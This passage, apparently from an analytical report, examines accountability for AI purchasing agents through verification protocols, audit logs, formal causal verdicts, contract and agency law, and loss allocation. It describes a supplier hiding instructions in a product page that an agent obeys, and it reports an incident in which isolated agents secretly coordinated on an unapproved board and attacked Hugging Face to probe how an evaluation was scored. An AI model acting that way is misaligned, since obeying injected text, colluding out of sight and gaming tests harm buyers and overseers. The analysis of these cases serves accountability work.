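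Kroehl combines the conditions because each one alone is easy to cheat. A company could invent 101 customers, but it would also have to get them past the filter, spread them over four clusters, keep every cluster under the cap and avoid a veto for 31 days. He builds the clusters from endorsements because a company can describe its subsidiaries however it likes.

### Testing the thresholds

The cap for a cluster on the test network is a maximum, so "≥ 34%" is an odd way to write it. If the cap is exactly 34%, then 11 parties in exactly three clusters can never pass. Kroehl says the settings can be met because the cap is at least $1/K$, but this overlooks the separate limit of 10% per party. A cluster of $n_j$ parties can hold at most $\min(Y, n_j X)$ of the weight, so the parties can pass only if

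$$\sum_j \min(Y,\, n_j X) \ge 100\%.$$

The best way to divide 11 parties is into clusters of 4, 4 and 3, which can hold at most 34 + 34 + 30 = 98%. Twelve equal parties in three clusters of four would pass, since each cluster would have 33.3%. Eleven equal parties in four clusters would also pass. One easy way to fix the mistake is to raise the cap to 37%.

The production settings have the opposite weakness, because they let a few parties hold almost all the weight. Suppose three clusters each contain three parties with 10% of the weight apiece, a fourth contains one party with 9%, and another 91 parties share the last 1%. This meets every condition on numbers and weights, yet ten parties have 99% of the weight. The weighting formula might rule this out, but Kroehl leaves the formula to a separate threshold specification, which his company describes as internal. Without the formula, outsiders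 can't repeat the calculation. They would also need the minimum trust score, which is missing from his table of thresholds.

Telling real independence from fake independence is harder. The company's technical specification, published under the name MolTrust, measures the overlap between two parties' endorsers with the ordinary Jaccard coefficient, which is the number they share divided by the number of different endorsers they have in total. Take two identities with 10 endorsers each, 8 of them shared:

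$$J = \frac{8}{10 + 10 - 8} = \frac{8}{12} \approx 0.67.$$

That is below the threshold of 0.8, so the identities count as independent. They would merge only if they shared 9 endorsers, which gives 9/11, or 0.82. One company could run a set of identities and keep them in separate clusters by giving each two endorsers of its own. MolTrust concedes that the method misses attackers who deliberately vary their endorsers. Kroehl doesn't define his "reciprocal" Jaccard coefficient, so his version may be somewhat stricter.

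The method can also make the opposite mistake. In a small industry, two genuine competitors may have nearly the same customers. If they share nine of their ten endorsers, the protocol treats them as one cluster.

The veto is another weak point. A single valid veto blocks the result, and anyone who passes the Sybil filter can lodge one, even without the minimum trust score. A consortium member that would prefer no evidence could therefore block it alone. The procedure also looks for vetoes in the data fixed on the starting date. As written, it would miss a veto lodged on day ten unless somebody published new data, which would have a new starting date.

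### Erasing a name from a permanent record

Permanent records can conflict with the right to erasure in EU data-protection law. That right belongs to people, so it matters here mainly for sole traders and named employees. Kroehl therefore puts only keyed commitments on the blockchains and keeps the names in a separate store with restricted access. A commitment could be made, for example, as

$$c = \mathrm{HMAC}(k, \text{name}),$$

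where $k$ is a secret key that stops outsiders from guessing names and checking their hashes. To erase someone, the key's holder destroys $k$. The commitment stays on the blockchain, but nobody can connect it with a name any more.

This works only if every copy of the key is destroyed, and it doesn't affect copies of the names that other people have already downloaded. Repeating the protocol's calculation also requires each party's weight and endorsements. Deleting these would make it impossible to recompute the old result, but if they are kept, a distinctive set of endorsers may still identify the trader. A marketplace that held the keys itself could use erasure to destroy evidence against it, so the members should agree on how long to keep records and who may destroy a key.

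At first, only checkers who have signed data-processing agreements would see the underlying data. Kroehl plans to replace this access later with zero-knowledge proofs of the calculation. These would protect confidentiality better than a contract does, but if the trust scores were false, the result would still be false even with a correct proof.

### One company supplies the inputs

Kroehl argues that the result doesn't depend on the registry's judgement, because every input comes from the published data. But the registry, which his own company runs, produces much of that data by calculating the trust scores and running the Sybil filter. MolTrust's staff also manually review suspicious clusters and decide which providers may verify identities. The registry therefore decides who is eligible to be counted, although it can't misreport the count without someone noticing.

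The starting bonus for new agents shows how much this can matter. The registry's operator can give a new agent $b$ extra points, which shrink with the number of days $d$ since registration and the number of outside endorsements $e$:

$$\text{bonus} = b \cdot \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{90} - \frac{e}{10}\right).$$

An agent with a 60-point bonus and two endorsements still has about 27 extra points after 31 days, when the waiting period ends. If relying parties get their scores the same way, the company could raise a relying party's score from 40 to 67, above a minimum of, say, 60. MolTrust requires the registry to show the bonus separately, so an outsider could at least notice it. Under its specification, users should also not treat trust scores as authoritative verdicts, but the protocol uses them that way when it excludes everyone below the minimum.

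### The conditions don't mention admissions

None of the protocol's five conditions refers to a rule, an applicant or a decision, so they don't support Kroehl's claim that the protocol turns the question "did the boundary-owner follow its own admission rules" into a fact that anyone can verify. Suppose two marketplaces have the same relying parties, weights and endorsements, but one admits every supplier that meets its rules and the other secretly refuses every competitor of its owners. The protocol gives the same result for both, so S40 can't use it to find out whether it was properly refused.

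The protocol's history probably explains the mismatch. In version 0.9 of the specification, from June 2026, CEP stands for "Combined Enforcement Protocol". MolTrust designed it to settle who may switch its system from recording violations to blocking them. For that purpose it makes sense to ask whether enough independent companies have joined and whether any group dominates. Kroehl kept the same conditions when he renamed the protocol to reflect its role as evidence and applied it to a different question.

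The signed verdicts his registry already issues come closer to what S40 needs, but they cover an agent's actions under its principal's grant. A marketplace's decision to admit a supplier would need a similar check against the marketplace's own rule.

Kroehl acknowledges several limits. The registry has only dozens of agents, far too few for a realistic test against a target of 101 relying parties. He calls the overlap threshold a rule of thumb that nobody has tested against serious attackers. For production use, the company still has to build a registry of relying parties with verified identities and clusters, a signal that shows whether the convention applies, and a way to publish entries on several blockchains. The zero-knowledge stage doesn't exist yet.

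He also writes for the company that sells the system, so his claims about what it can do need independent testing. MolTrust's *Publications* page still described the protocol as "designed" in its entry for version 0.9. In October 2026, the company replaced that version with 0.10, which adds a chapter on detecting leaks.

### An audit of the decisions themselves

S40 needs evidence about how the marketplace decides on applications. The tools from earlier sections are enough to provide it:

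1. **A dated rule.** The marketplace publishes each version of its admission rule and logs its hash before the version takes effect.
2. **A signed receipt for every application.** The receipt contains a serial number, the time, a hash of the application with its attachments, and the version of the rule that applies.
3. **A signed decision with its reason.** The marketplace states the outcome, the clause it relied on and the facts it found.
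4. **A log.** The receipts and decisions go into a transparency log. Several members and suppliers co-sign its roots, so the marketplace can't show them different versions.

Suppose version 3 of the marketplace's admission rule took effect on 1 September 2026. The marketplace must admit a supplier that has traded for at least three years, has delivered at least 95% of its last 200 orders on time and has at least €1 million of insurance cover. It must refuse any other supplier, and it has 14 days to decide. Anyone with the rule and the facts about an applicant can work out the correct decision.

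S40 applies on 5 October. It has traded for six years and delivered 97% of its orders on time. What it can prove depends on what happens next:

| What happens | What S40 needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| The marketplace refuses S40 for low insurance, although its cover is €1.2 million | Its receipt and application, the insurer's signed certificate and the decision | A breach, without anyone else's records |
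| The marketplace refuses S40 under version 4, which it published on 9 October | Its receipt, which specifies version 3, and the decision | A breach, without anyone else's records |
| No decision arrives by 19 October | Its receipt | A breach, unless the marketplace can produce a decision that it logged in time |
| The marketplace refuses S40 with cover of €800,000 but has admitted S41 with €700,000 | S41's application and decision as well | Unequal treatment |
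| The marketplace refuses S40 as "not in the interests of the marketplace" | Every decision under that clause | A suspicious pattern at most |

The marketplace might refuse to issue a receipt. S40 can itself log a hash of its application, but that only shows the application existed. To prove delivery, S40 could send the application through a third party, as in the exchange of signatures described earlier.

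A signed decision should also include how to challenge it. Pinto (2026), in *Contestability Bindings for Authorized Agent Actions*, gives the example of a platform that has an agent suspend a woman's account. The authorisation and the receipt may be valid, yet neither necessarily includes where she can object, the deadline, or who chose the body that will hear her objection. His proposal, an individual Internet-Draft, would attach this information to the authorisation so that nobody can change it without detection after the action.

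Pinto points out that the information is useless if she has to log into the suspended account to read it. S40 similarly needs to read its decision without a marketplace account. Pinto also wants the time limit for objections to run from an event that others can confirm, so the marketplace can't shorten it by claiming to have sent the letter earlier. His checking software can report that one side alone chose the body that hears objections, but it never labels that body "independent", because signatures can't be used to establish independence.

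### When other suppliers' records are needed

If S40's cover is only €800,000, the refusal is correct and its file looks fine. The problem is in the file for S41, which belongs to one of the owners and got in with even less cover.

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, examined this difficulty for computer systems that explain their decisions to users. They compare such a system with a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and blames something else. The facts about each person consist of a part $x_l$ that the bouncer may consider and a part $x_d$ that he may not. His decisions $C$ are legitimate only if changing the forbidden part never changes the outcome:

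$$C(x_l, x_d) = C(x_l, x_d') \quad \text{for all } x_l, x_d, x_d'.$$

A dishonest service can decide a person's case on forbidden grounds, then give as its explanation an invented, innocent rule that would have produced the same decision. Le Merrer and Trédan show that such a rule always exists, because it only has to fit one case. The person can confirm that the explanation is true of them and matches the outcome, but can't tell whether the service applies the rule to anyone else.

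A dated rule makes this much harder for the marketplace, because it has to justify the refusal with a rule it published before S40 applied. It can still waive the rule for suppliers it favours. As Le Merrer and Trédan explain, false reasons lead to inconsistent answers somewhere, but finding the inconsistency takes several cases. Campaigners test a nightclub by sending people who differ only in the suspect feature. An auditor would find it much harder to send a marketplace two matched pump suppliers, each with a six-year trading history.

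S40 could instead ask for other suppliers' records, but a small sample probably won't help. Suppose the marketplace has decided 200 other applications and improperly admitted 4 of those suppliers. If S40 sees 10 of the records at random, the chance that they include at least one of the four is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{190}{4}}{\binom{200}{4}} \approx 0.19.$$

With 100 records, the chance is about 94%. Pooling records with other refused suppliers wouldn't expose these cases, because the favoured suppliers were admitted and have no reason to share their files.

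Publishing all the files would expose suppliers' commercial details to their competitors. An auditor chosen by members and suppliers together could read the files in confidence. Cryptography is an alternative, which *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed for automated decisions in general. The abstract of a talk, *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, describes audit logs that combine commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, so that the public can check that all the decisions followed the same policy.

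Here the marketplace would commit to its rule and to each supplier's facts, then prove for every decision that the rule gives that outcome. It couldn't produce a valid proof for admitting S41 with €700,000 of cover. But it could falsely enter the cover as €1.7 million, so the proof should also show that the figure comes from a certificate signed by the insurer.

The marketplace could also admit S41 without logging the admission. Buyers can catch this by comparing the log with the suppliers that sell on the marketplace. A supplier that takes orders without a logged admission is direct evidence that the log is incomplete. Unlike S40, the firm's purchasing agent can easily make this comparison, because it sees which suppliers offer pumps.

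### What discretion hides

These methods work best when the rule determines the outcome. If the rule also lets the marketplace refuse any supplier "in the interests of the marketplace", nobody can recompute that judgement, and the marketplace can again choose its reason after making its decision. A zero-knowledge proof could confirm only that the rule allowed a refusal.

The log can still reveal a pattern. If competitors of the owners make up a fifth of the qualified applicants and the marketplace uses the clause five times, each time against a competitor, the probability of this happening by chance is roughly

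$$0.2^5 = 0.00032,$$

or about 1 in 3,000. That would justify an investigation, but it isn't proof, because those five suppliers might have had something else in common, such as a history of selling counterfeit parts.

Removing all discretion would create other problems. If the marketplace published its exact fraud tests, fraudsters could prepare for them. It could instead keep the tests secret and log only a commitment to them, which an auditor could open later. For the remaining judgement calls, it could require written reasons and a vote by named members that don't compete with the applicant. The log would then show who made each decision, though nobody could calculate whether it was right.

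A random draw can also hide favouritism. If 20 qualified suppliers compete for 5 places and the marketplace draws lots, it can repeat the draw in private until the suppliers it favours win, and the result will still look legitimate. The marketplace should therefore publish its selection formula in advance and apply it to a random number that an outside source releases only after applications close.

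The owners can also put the favouritism into the rule itself. If they vote to require ten years of trading, and S40 is the only interested supplier with less than that, every later refusal will follow the rule. S40 would then have to challenge the rule, perhaps under competition law. The log could at least show when the owners changed the rule and, if the charter requires signed votes, who voted for the change.

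## Working out who caused a violation and who answers for it

S40 can complain only about the marketplace, which alone decides who may sell there. An order that exceeds the firm's limit involves several parties. Suppose the grant allows 5,000 euros per order, but the purchasing agent orders pumps for 6,000 from marketplace A, and A accepts. The firm blames the operator. The operator replies that A had seen the grant and should have refused the order. A replies that it never agreed to enforce its customers' spending limits.

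The firm needs to know who caused the violation and who has to pay for it. It can use logic to determine the cause fairly exactly. Who pays depends on contracts and the law, and the party that pays may not be the one that caused the loss.

### The smallest group whose conduct was enough

Künnemann and colleagues, who devised the example of the hospital monitor, start from a protocol that specifies what each party should do. A party that does anything else deviates. They don't try to find everyone who deviated, since parties can deviate in secret or without doing any harm. They look for those whose deviation caused the violation. A group $S$ is a cause if it meets three conditions:

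1. The violation happened, and everyone in $S$ deviated.
2. If only the members of $S$ had deviated and everyone else had followed the protocol, the violation would still have happened.
3. No smaller group within $S$ meets the first two conditions.

Write $\varphi$ for the rule, $t$ for what happened and $D(t)$ for the set of dishonest parties, meaning those that were free to deviate. The correct verdict is the set of all such groups:

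$$V(t) = \{\, S : \neg\varphi(t) \text{ and } S \text{ is minimal such that } \exists t':\ r(t,t'),\ D(t') = S,\ \neg\varphi(t') \,\}.$$

Here $t'$ is an alternative course of events, and the relation $r$ determines which alternatives are considered. A protocol provides accountability for the rule if someone can always work out $V(t)$ from the available evidence, without having seen everything that happened.

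Parties in the same group caused the violation together, while separate groups were each enough on their own. For the purchasing agent, the verdict depends heavily on what the parties had agreed:

| What the parties agreed | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A has no duty to check amounts | The agent orders for €6,000 and A accepts | {{operator}} |
| A must refuse orders above €5,000 | The agent orders for €6,000 and A accepts | {{operator, A}} |
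| A has no duty to check amounts | The agents of two operators each place an over-limit order | {{first operator}, {second operator}} |
| A must report its monthly total to B, and B must refuse orders that break the joint limit of €20,000 | A reports €8,000 instead of €12,000, so B accepts a sixth order for €3,000 | {{operator, A}} |
| Each of two operators may spend €20,000, but the firm wants to spend no more than €20,000 in all | Each operator spends €15,000 | {∅} |

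If A has to check amounts, A and the operator jointly caused the violation. The operator's deviation alone is not enough, because an honest A would have refused the order. A's deviation alone is not enough either, because an honest operator's agent would never have sent the order and A can't forge one without the agent's key. If A has no duty to check amounts, it followed the protocol by accepting the order, and the operator is the only cause.

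In the fourth case, B has sold goods for 8,000 euros and believes A has sold the same amount. An order for 3,000 euros seems to bring the total to 19,000, so B rightly accepts it, and the verdict clears B.

In the last case, the firm's rule fails although nobody deviated from the protocol. Morio and Künnemann (2021), in *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants*, require the rule to hold whenever all parties follow the protocol. If it doesn't, they regard either the protocol or the rule as badly defined. Here the firm issued two grants that didn't fit its budget. Bucci and Lu warn of the same problem in chains of automated systems, where every component can stay within its authority while the result exceeds what the principal intended.

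The definition also handles a case where the usual test of cause fails. Under that test, a person's act caused the harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose three companies own the marketplace, decide on applications by majority vote, and all vote to refuse S40 although it qualifies. Each can say that its vote made no difference, since the other two would have been enough. Under the definition, any two votes are a sufficient cause, so the verdict is {{1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3}}, which includes all three owners.

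The verdict can't establish what share of the loss A bears or whether A should have had a duty to check.

### What would have happened otherwise

Künnemann and colleagues use a second version of their hospital example to show how much depends on which alternatives count. A doctor can obtain the file of another doctor's patient either by signing the request alone or by signing it and having the chief of medicine approve it. Suppose the doctor and the chief plan an improper request together and use the second method.

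Most people would blame both the doctor and the chief. But the doctor could have obtained the file alone by the first route, and if that alternative counts, the doctor alone is a sufficient cause. The pair is then no longer the smallest sufficient group, so the chief no longer counts as a cause.

The doctor didn't use the first route, so one solution is to count only alternatives in which the trusted monitor takes the same steps it actually took. The monitor handles the two routes differently, so the first no longer counts and the verdict is {{doctor, chief}}.

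Criminal lawyers sometimes solve a similar problem by describing the harm more precisely. Suppose someone poisons a man and someone else shoots him dead before the poison works. Without the shot, he would still have died, but not from a bullet. Künnemann and colleagues don't use this approach in their proofs because it relies on intuition about which harms are of the same kind.

Their software checked the second hospital protocol in about three seconds. Their first design had contained two accidental mistakes, which the software found in five seconds. One let an attacker pass off one type of request as another, so the verdict could include someone who had done nothing wrong.

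The firm can face the chief's excuse too. Suppose it lets an employee approve orders above 5,000 euros, and the employee and the operator together push through a dishonest order for 6,000. If A's software also has a fault that lets large orders through without approval, the employee will argue that the operator could have pushed the order through alone. To answer this, the firm needs a record from A of the route the order took, as well as its amount.

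### Evidence that fits two stories

Sometimes nobody can work out the correct verdict. In an example called Whodunit, one party sends a value to a judge and to a second party, who forwards it to the judge. The judge receives two different values. Either the first party sent different values or the second changed the one it received, and the judge can't tell which.

The firm's limit could cause the same dispute. Suppose the firm tells A that the limit is 5,000 euros, but the operator tells A that it is 50,000. If neither message is signed, A can't know whether the firm gave them different limits or the operator lied. If the firm has to sign the limit and the operator has to forward the signature, the operator can't invent a limit. Two different signed limits for the same grant would then be evidence against the firm.

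A verdict of {{firm}, {operator}} would mean that both had deviated and that each had done enough to cause the violation, so it would not express this doubt.

Accusers can also lie. Kroll's scheme for accountable algorithms lets an authority prove that its decisions follow a fixed policy. The scheme originally held only the authority to account, and later analysis showed that anyone subject to a decision could falsely accuse it of cheating. Künnemann and colleagues fixed this by having both sides sign their messages and having the person commit to their own data. S40 would similarly have to sign its application, so it couldn't later claim to have reported more insurance cover than it did.

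In the repaired scheme, a journalist or any member of the public can work out the verdict from the log and the accusation, so no official judge is necessary. But they need an independent way to check whether the result was correct, and the authority can still stall by publishing an invalid proof.

The analysis so far treats the wrongdoers as if one adversary controlled them. Künnemann, Garg and Backes (2021) drop that assumption in *Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting*, which creates a problem. Suppose a salesperson at A privately offers the operator a commission for large orders, and the operator sends an over-limit order only because of the offer. The salesperson and the operator both caused the violation, but anyone who can't see the offer has the same evidence as if the operator had acted alone. An operator that did act alone could also claim that A had prompted it.

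They conclude that if wrongdoers can talk in private, no protocol can be guaranteed to identify all of them. They propose assuming the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, such as the one with the least communication between wrongdoers. Everyone named in the resulting verdict did deviate, but an instigator may be left out. The standard verification tools rely on an unstated assumption of this kind. Künnemann, Garg and Backes prove that using these tools is equivalent to assuming that wrongdoers never communicate with each other and never make their behaviour conditional.

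The original method also requires its user to list every party in advance, which is impossible in a marketplace where new agents arrive daily. Morio and Künnemann replace the list with patterns that contain a variable. The pattern "$x$ signed an order above $x$'s limit, and a marketplace carried it out" matches every operator for which this is true, and the verdict includes all the matches.

Few designers have applied any of this. *Bridging Theory and Practice* (Tudorache, Kurtev and van den Brand, 2026) reviewed 53 studies that used either of two leading tools to verify security protocols. It counted 38 cases in which researchers checked authentication and only 7 in which they checked accountability. One likely reason is that a designer who verifies accountability has to model the evidence and the judge as well as the messages.

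### Where a verdict on keys stops

In the automated method, a party becomes dishonest when it gives up its secret keys to the adversary, willingly or not. An operator that took part in a fraud can therefore appear in the same verdict as one whose keys were stolen. Künnemann, Garg and Backes distinguish such a verdict from legal blame, which also requires intent and foreseeability.

Carelessness alone isn't enough to include a party in the verdict. In one example, a party hands its signing key to someone who never uses it, while another party causes a violation alone. The first party was reckless, but the verdict doesn't include it. If a colleague had used the key to fake an approval, the first party and the colleague would have jointly caused the violation. The firm may want a contract that penalises the operator for leaving keys unprotected, even if nobody steals them.

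A manipulated agent raises a different problem. Suppose supplier S17 hides instructions in its product page, the agent obeys them and the order comes to 6,000 euros. The order was signed with the operator's key, so the operator deviated. S17 deviated too if the marketplace's rules forbid such instructions. As in the hospital example, whether S17 is named as a cause depends on which alternatives count. The operator could have sent the same order without any hidden instructions, and if that alternative counts, S17 is not named. If only alternatives that follow the actual course of events count, the operator and S17 are a joint cause.

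To make that case, the operator needs a copy of the page as the agent saw it, because S17 can change the page within minutes. The operator's own copy is weak evidence because the operator could have written the instructions itself. A hash of each page, signed by the marketplace, would be much stronger evidence. If the manipulated order had stayed within every limit, as in the earlier example of six pumps at 800 euros, checking the limits would have revealed no violation, even though the firm overpaid.

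The company that supplies the language model usually holds no key in the transaction. If it secretly substitutes a cheaper model, it breaks its contract, and a proof of inference could expose this. If it delivers the promised model and the model misreads a price, there is no deviation to find, because nobody has specified the correct output for every input. The verdict then includes only the operator, even though checking every order may have been the operator's only way to prevent the mistake.

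Finally, a key may have no traceable owner. A program can generate its own keys, hold cryptocurrency and rent a server, and a verdict against it identifies only a key. Bucci and Lu argue that identifying only the immediate actor isn't enough when a person or institution must be held accountable. If an agent has a grant, the signatures lead back to the principal even if the operator has vanished. A marketplace that accepts an agent with no grant and no known operator must assume it will bear the losses itself.

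Nobody has fully worked out how responsibility passes along a chain of agents. Zhao's method tests claims about agents against records, but Zhao leaves responsibility across chains of delegating agents to future work.

### Who is bound by the order

In court, the first dispute over the 6,000-euro order would probably be whether the firm has to pay for the pumps at all.

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, covers contracts made by software. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what they did or looked at the terms. The official commentary treats such an agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results, so a firm can't disown an order just because no employee saw it.

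UETA attributes an electronic signature to a person if it was that person's act, and it allows any kind of evidence of this, including how well a security procedure worked. A valid signature helps the supplier, but the firm can still try to prove theft.

The grant's 5,000-euro limit helps the firm even when nobody uses it to block the order. Under older rules about human agents, a principal is generally bound if its conduct gives the other side good reason to believe that the agent has authority. A supplier that never saw the limit has a reasonable argument that the firm must pay, but a marketplace that received the signed grant with the limit in it has a much weaker one.

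The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) reached a similar position in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. The parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions, and if they haven't, the model law attributes an action to whoever uses the system for that purpose. The other side can't rely on an action if the system's user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew this or should have known. For example, a supplier that had sold the firm six pumps a month for years would have trouble enforcing an order from the agent for 6,000. The model law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

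These rules mostly settle who is bound by a contract. Other rules deal with harm or with the duties of the companies involved:

- **California's AB 316** has applied since 1 January 2026. Someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. The operator couldn't blame "the agent", but it could blame A or the supplier of the model.
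- **The EU's AI Act** requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically (Article 12). People who oversee them must be able to understand their limitations and stay aware of the tendency to trust automated output too readily (Article 14). As Zhao reports, these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. They would produce evidence for a dispute, but they don't settle who pays.
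- **Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI**, from January 2026, is voluntary. Organisations remain accountable for the agents they deploy. The framework advises them to divide duties clearly among their own staff and the developers, suppliers and users outside, and to choose points at which a person must approve an action.

None of these rules alone assigns the loss on the 6,000-euro order. UETA may bind the firm to the supplier, and the firm then has to recover its money from the operator under their contract. The firm could owe the supplier the full price even though the operator is the only cause in the formal verdict.

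### A customer's permission and a platform's refusal

The main question in the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity was who was acting through the software. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the trial judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. In that case, the Ninth Circuit had held that users' permission didn't entitle a company to keep accessing Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Amazon similarly complained that Perplexity had ignored repeated requests to stop and had disguised its assistant as a human shopper.

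The appeals court avoided the conflict between the two permissions by treating the customer as the visitor. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes", according to Ballard Spahr (2026). Temporary stays had kept the trial judge's ban from taking effect. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider. The ruling was still in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

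The ruling is good for companies that build agents and for customers who want to choose their own software. In *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* (2026), the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that it and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the computer-crime laws.

The court's reasoning can also hurt customers. If the customer is the one who enters the store, the customer is the obvious party to hold responsible when the store's terms prohibit agents. Suppose marketplace A bans automated buyers and the firm's agent logs in with the firm's account. Under the court's reasoning the firm is the visitor, so A could close the firm's account and perhaps sue it for breach of contract, even if the operator chose to ignore the ban.

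The purchasing agent's operator shouldn't count on the same result. In a passage quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the court said that Perplexity's assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", whereas the purchasing agent may buy parts for a month without any instructions.

### When no company stands behind the software

In September 2022, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator of derivatives markets, sued Ooki DAO for running an illegal trading platform. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose members govern software on a blockchain by voting with tokens. The platform's founders had handed control of its software to the DAO. Ooki DAO had no registered company or office, so the CFTC delivered the court papers through a help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum.

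The judge accepted this and treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people with a common purpose, which can be sued under its own name. Nobody appeared to defend it, so in June 2023 the court entered a default judgment with a penalty of $643,542. The court also banned the DAO from trading and ordered it and its web hosting and domain name providers to shut down the website. The founders and their company had already settled for $250,000.

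The case shows that people can't avoid liability just by replacing a company with software and votes. It is a weak precedent beyond that, because no lawyer for the DAO contested the claims. The judgment was against the DAO as a group and left open whether each token holder would have to pay. The CFTC had argued that holders became members by voting. Under that argument, a small holder who votes would be more exposed to liability than a large holder who doesn't.

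A purchasing agent with no known operator might not even have voters. A claimant would have to look for whoever launched it, pays for its server or receives its profits. If that search fails, only the companies that host the agent or process its payments can act against it, as the hosting and domain companies could against Ooki's website.

### Two incidents in 2026

Two cases involving OpenAI's agents show how attribution works when the operator is well known. In July, agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In June, an agent opened files in a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

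| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| When the agents acted | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| When OpenAI learned of it | 20 July | August |
| First disclosure or notice | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July | OpenAI told Australia's government on 10 September |
| Time from the act to OpenAI's discovery | 7 to 9 days | At least 6 weeks |

Hugging Face knew that it was under attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were likely responsible. A victim can see from its logs what reached its servers, but connecting that activity to a particular agent normally requires the operator's logs as well. In the Medicare case, OpenAI notified the government twelve weeks after the act. It took at least six weeks to discover what had happened and at least another ten days to report it.

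Outsiders later examined the Hugging Face attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how an evaluation was scored. OpenAI and the research group Redwood published reports on the same day. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the breach, according to Axios.

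The formal verdict is {{OpenAI}} whether one agent took part or 700, because one company ran them all. The message board would have mattered more if the agents had belonged to different operators. Their exchanges would then have been the kind of private communication that can hide an instigator, and an investigator would have needed access to several companies' records.

In both cases, OpenAI was using its own agents, so there was no dispute over what a customer had authorized. The outcome also depended on OpenAI searching its own logs and reporting what it found. A large company under close public attention has good reasons to do so, but a small operator with few customers could stay silent, and the victim might never learn whose agent it was. The firm should therefore require its operator to keep logs for a fixed period, review them and report incidents within a set number of days.

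### Where responsibility should rest

Holding the principal responsible is simple for outsiders, because a supplier can identify the firm from the signed grant without understanding how the agent works. The firm also chose to delegate, set the limits and receives the goods. If it weren't bound, it could keep the orders that turned out well and disown the rest. But the firm can't inspect or correct the operator's software, and a private customer is in an even weaker position. If the principal bore every loss permanently, the operator would have little reason to be careful.

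The operator controls the agent's instructions, software, keys and logs, so it can usually prevent a breach most cheaply. For example, a counter in its gateway would stop the agent from exceeding the monthly limit. The operator can also spread the cost of insurance across many customers. Its strongest objection is that it may be blamed for other people's mistakes, such as a grant that the firm wrote carelessly or a fault in a model the operator only rents. An operator that is always liable might also keep fewer logs, since they can be used against it. The firm can discourage this with a contract under which missing logs count against the operator.

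The argument for holding the model's developer responsible is that if a model obeys hidden instructions, thousands of operators may have the same problem, and the developer can reduce it for all of them with one update. But the developer doesn't know that this agent is buying pumps or what the limit is. If it had to pay for every bad purchase, it would probably forbid such uses or charge much more for them. It seems fairer to hold the developer to specific promises, such as serving the model it advertises and reporting known weaknesses promptly.

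A boundary owner such as A earns fees from each sale and sees every order before it takes effect. Checking an order for 6,000 against a limit of 5,000 takes A almost no effort. A can also remove a product page with hidden instructions, which protects every agent that visits. However, liability gives A an excuse to demand more data and turn away agents from unfamiliar operators. In a marketplace owned by competitors, that would add to power that is already hard to restrain.

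Shared responsibility is the approach of Singapore's framework, and it matches how failures happen, since several parties often had a chance to prevent the same one. The danger is that each relies on the others to do the checking, and that a dispute about a few thousand euros turns into a lawsuit with five defendants. Sharing works better if the contract assigns each task to someone who has the information and the power to do it:

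| Failure | Who is well placed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| One order exceeds €5,000 | The operator, and A if it receives the grant |
| The orders at A and B exceed €20,000 in total | The operator or the firm's payment provider |
| A product page contains hidden instructions | The marketplace |
| The agent obeys hidden instructions | The operator and the model's developer |
| Two grants don't fit the firm's budget | The firm |
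| The marketplace refuses a qualified supplier | The marketplace |

This seems the best option, provided the supplier can still deal only with the firm and doesn't have to find out who failed. The others can settle the loss among themselves.

Suppose A had agreed to refuse orders above 5,000 euros and to share the loss equally with the operator if both failed. The firm returns the pumps, and A can resell them only at a loss of 1,500 euros. The operator and A then owe 750 euros each. If the operator has gone out of business, A bears the full 1,500, so A has a good reason to check amounts and ask new operators for a deposit.

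## Making a finding count

Finding the operator responsible doesn't return the firm's money. Nobody can order every marketplace to shut the operator out, so any consequence has to come from people using powers they already have.

| Sanction | Who acts | On what evidence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to deal | Each customer, supplier or marketplace for itself | Whatever convinces that party | Others keep dealing with the offender |
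| Loss of reputation | Anyone who reads the record | Proofs that strangers can check, or ratings they choose to believe | Fake ratings, fear of retaliation, a new name |
| Withheld payment | Whoever still owes money | Its own records | The sum is too small, or the payer is the dishonest one |
| Forfeited deposit | The deposit's holder, or a program | Whatever the deposit agreement requires | The deposit is too small, or the holder favours one side |
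| Arbitration | An arbitrator named in the contract | Documents and witnesses | It costs too much for small sums, or the loser has no assets |
| Court judgment | A judge | Whatever local law admits | Delay, borders, or no known defendant |

Withholding payment is the quickest way for a firm to enforce a finding against an operator, because the firm needs nobody's permission. But an operator that earns 2% on 20,000 euros of monthly orders is owed only 400 euros a month, which won't cover a loss of 3,000 euros.

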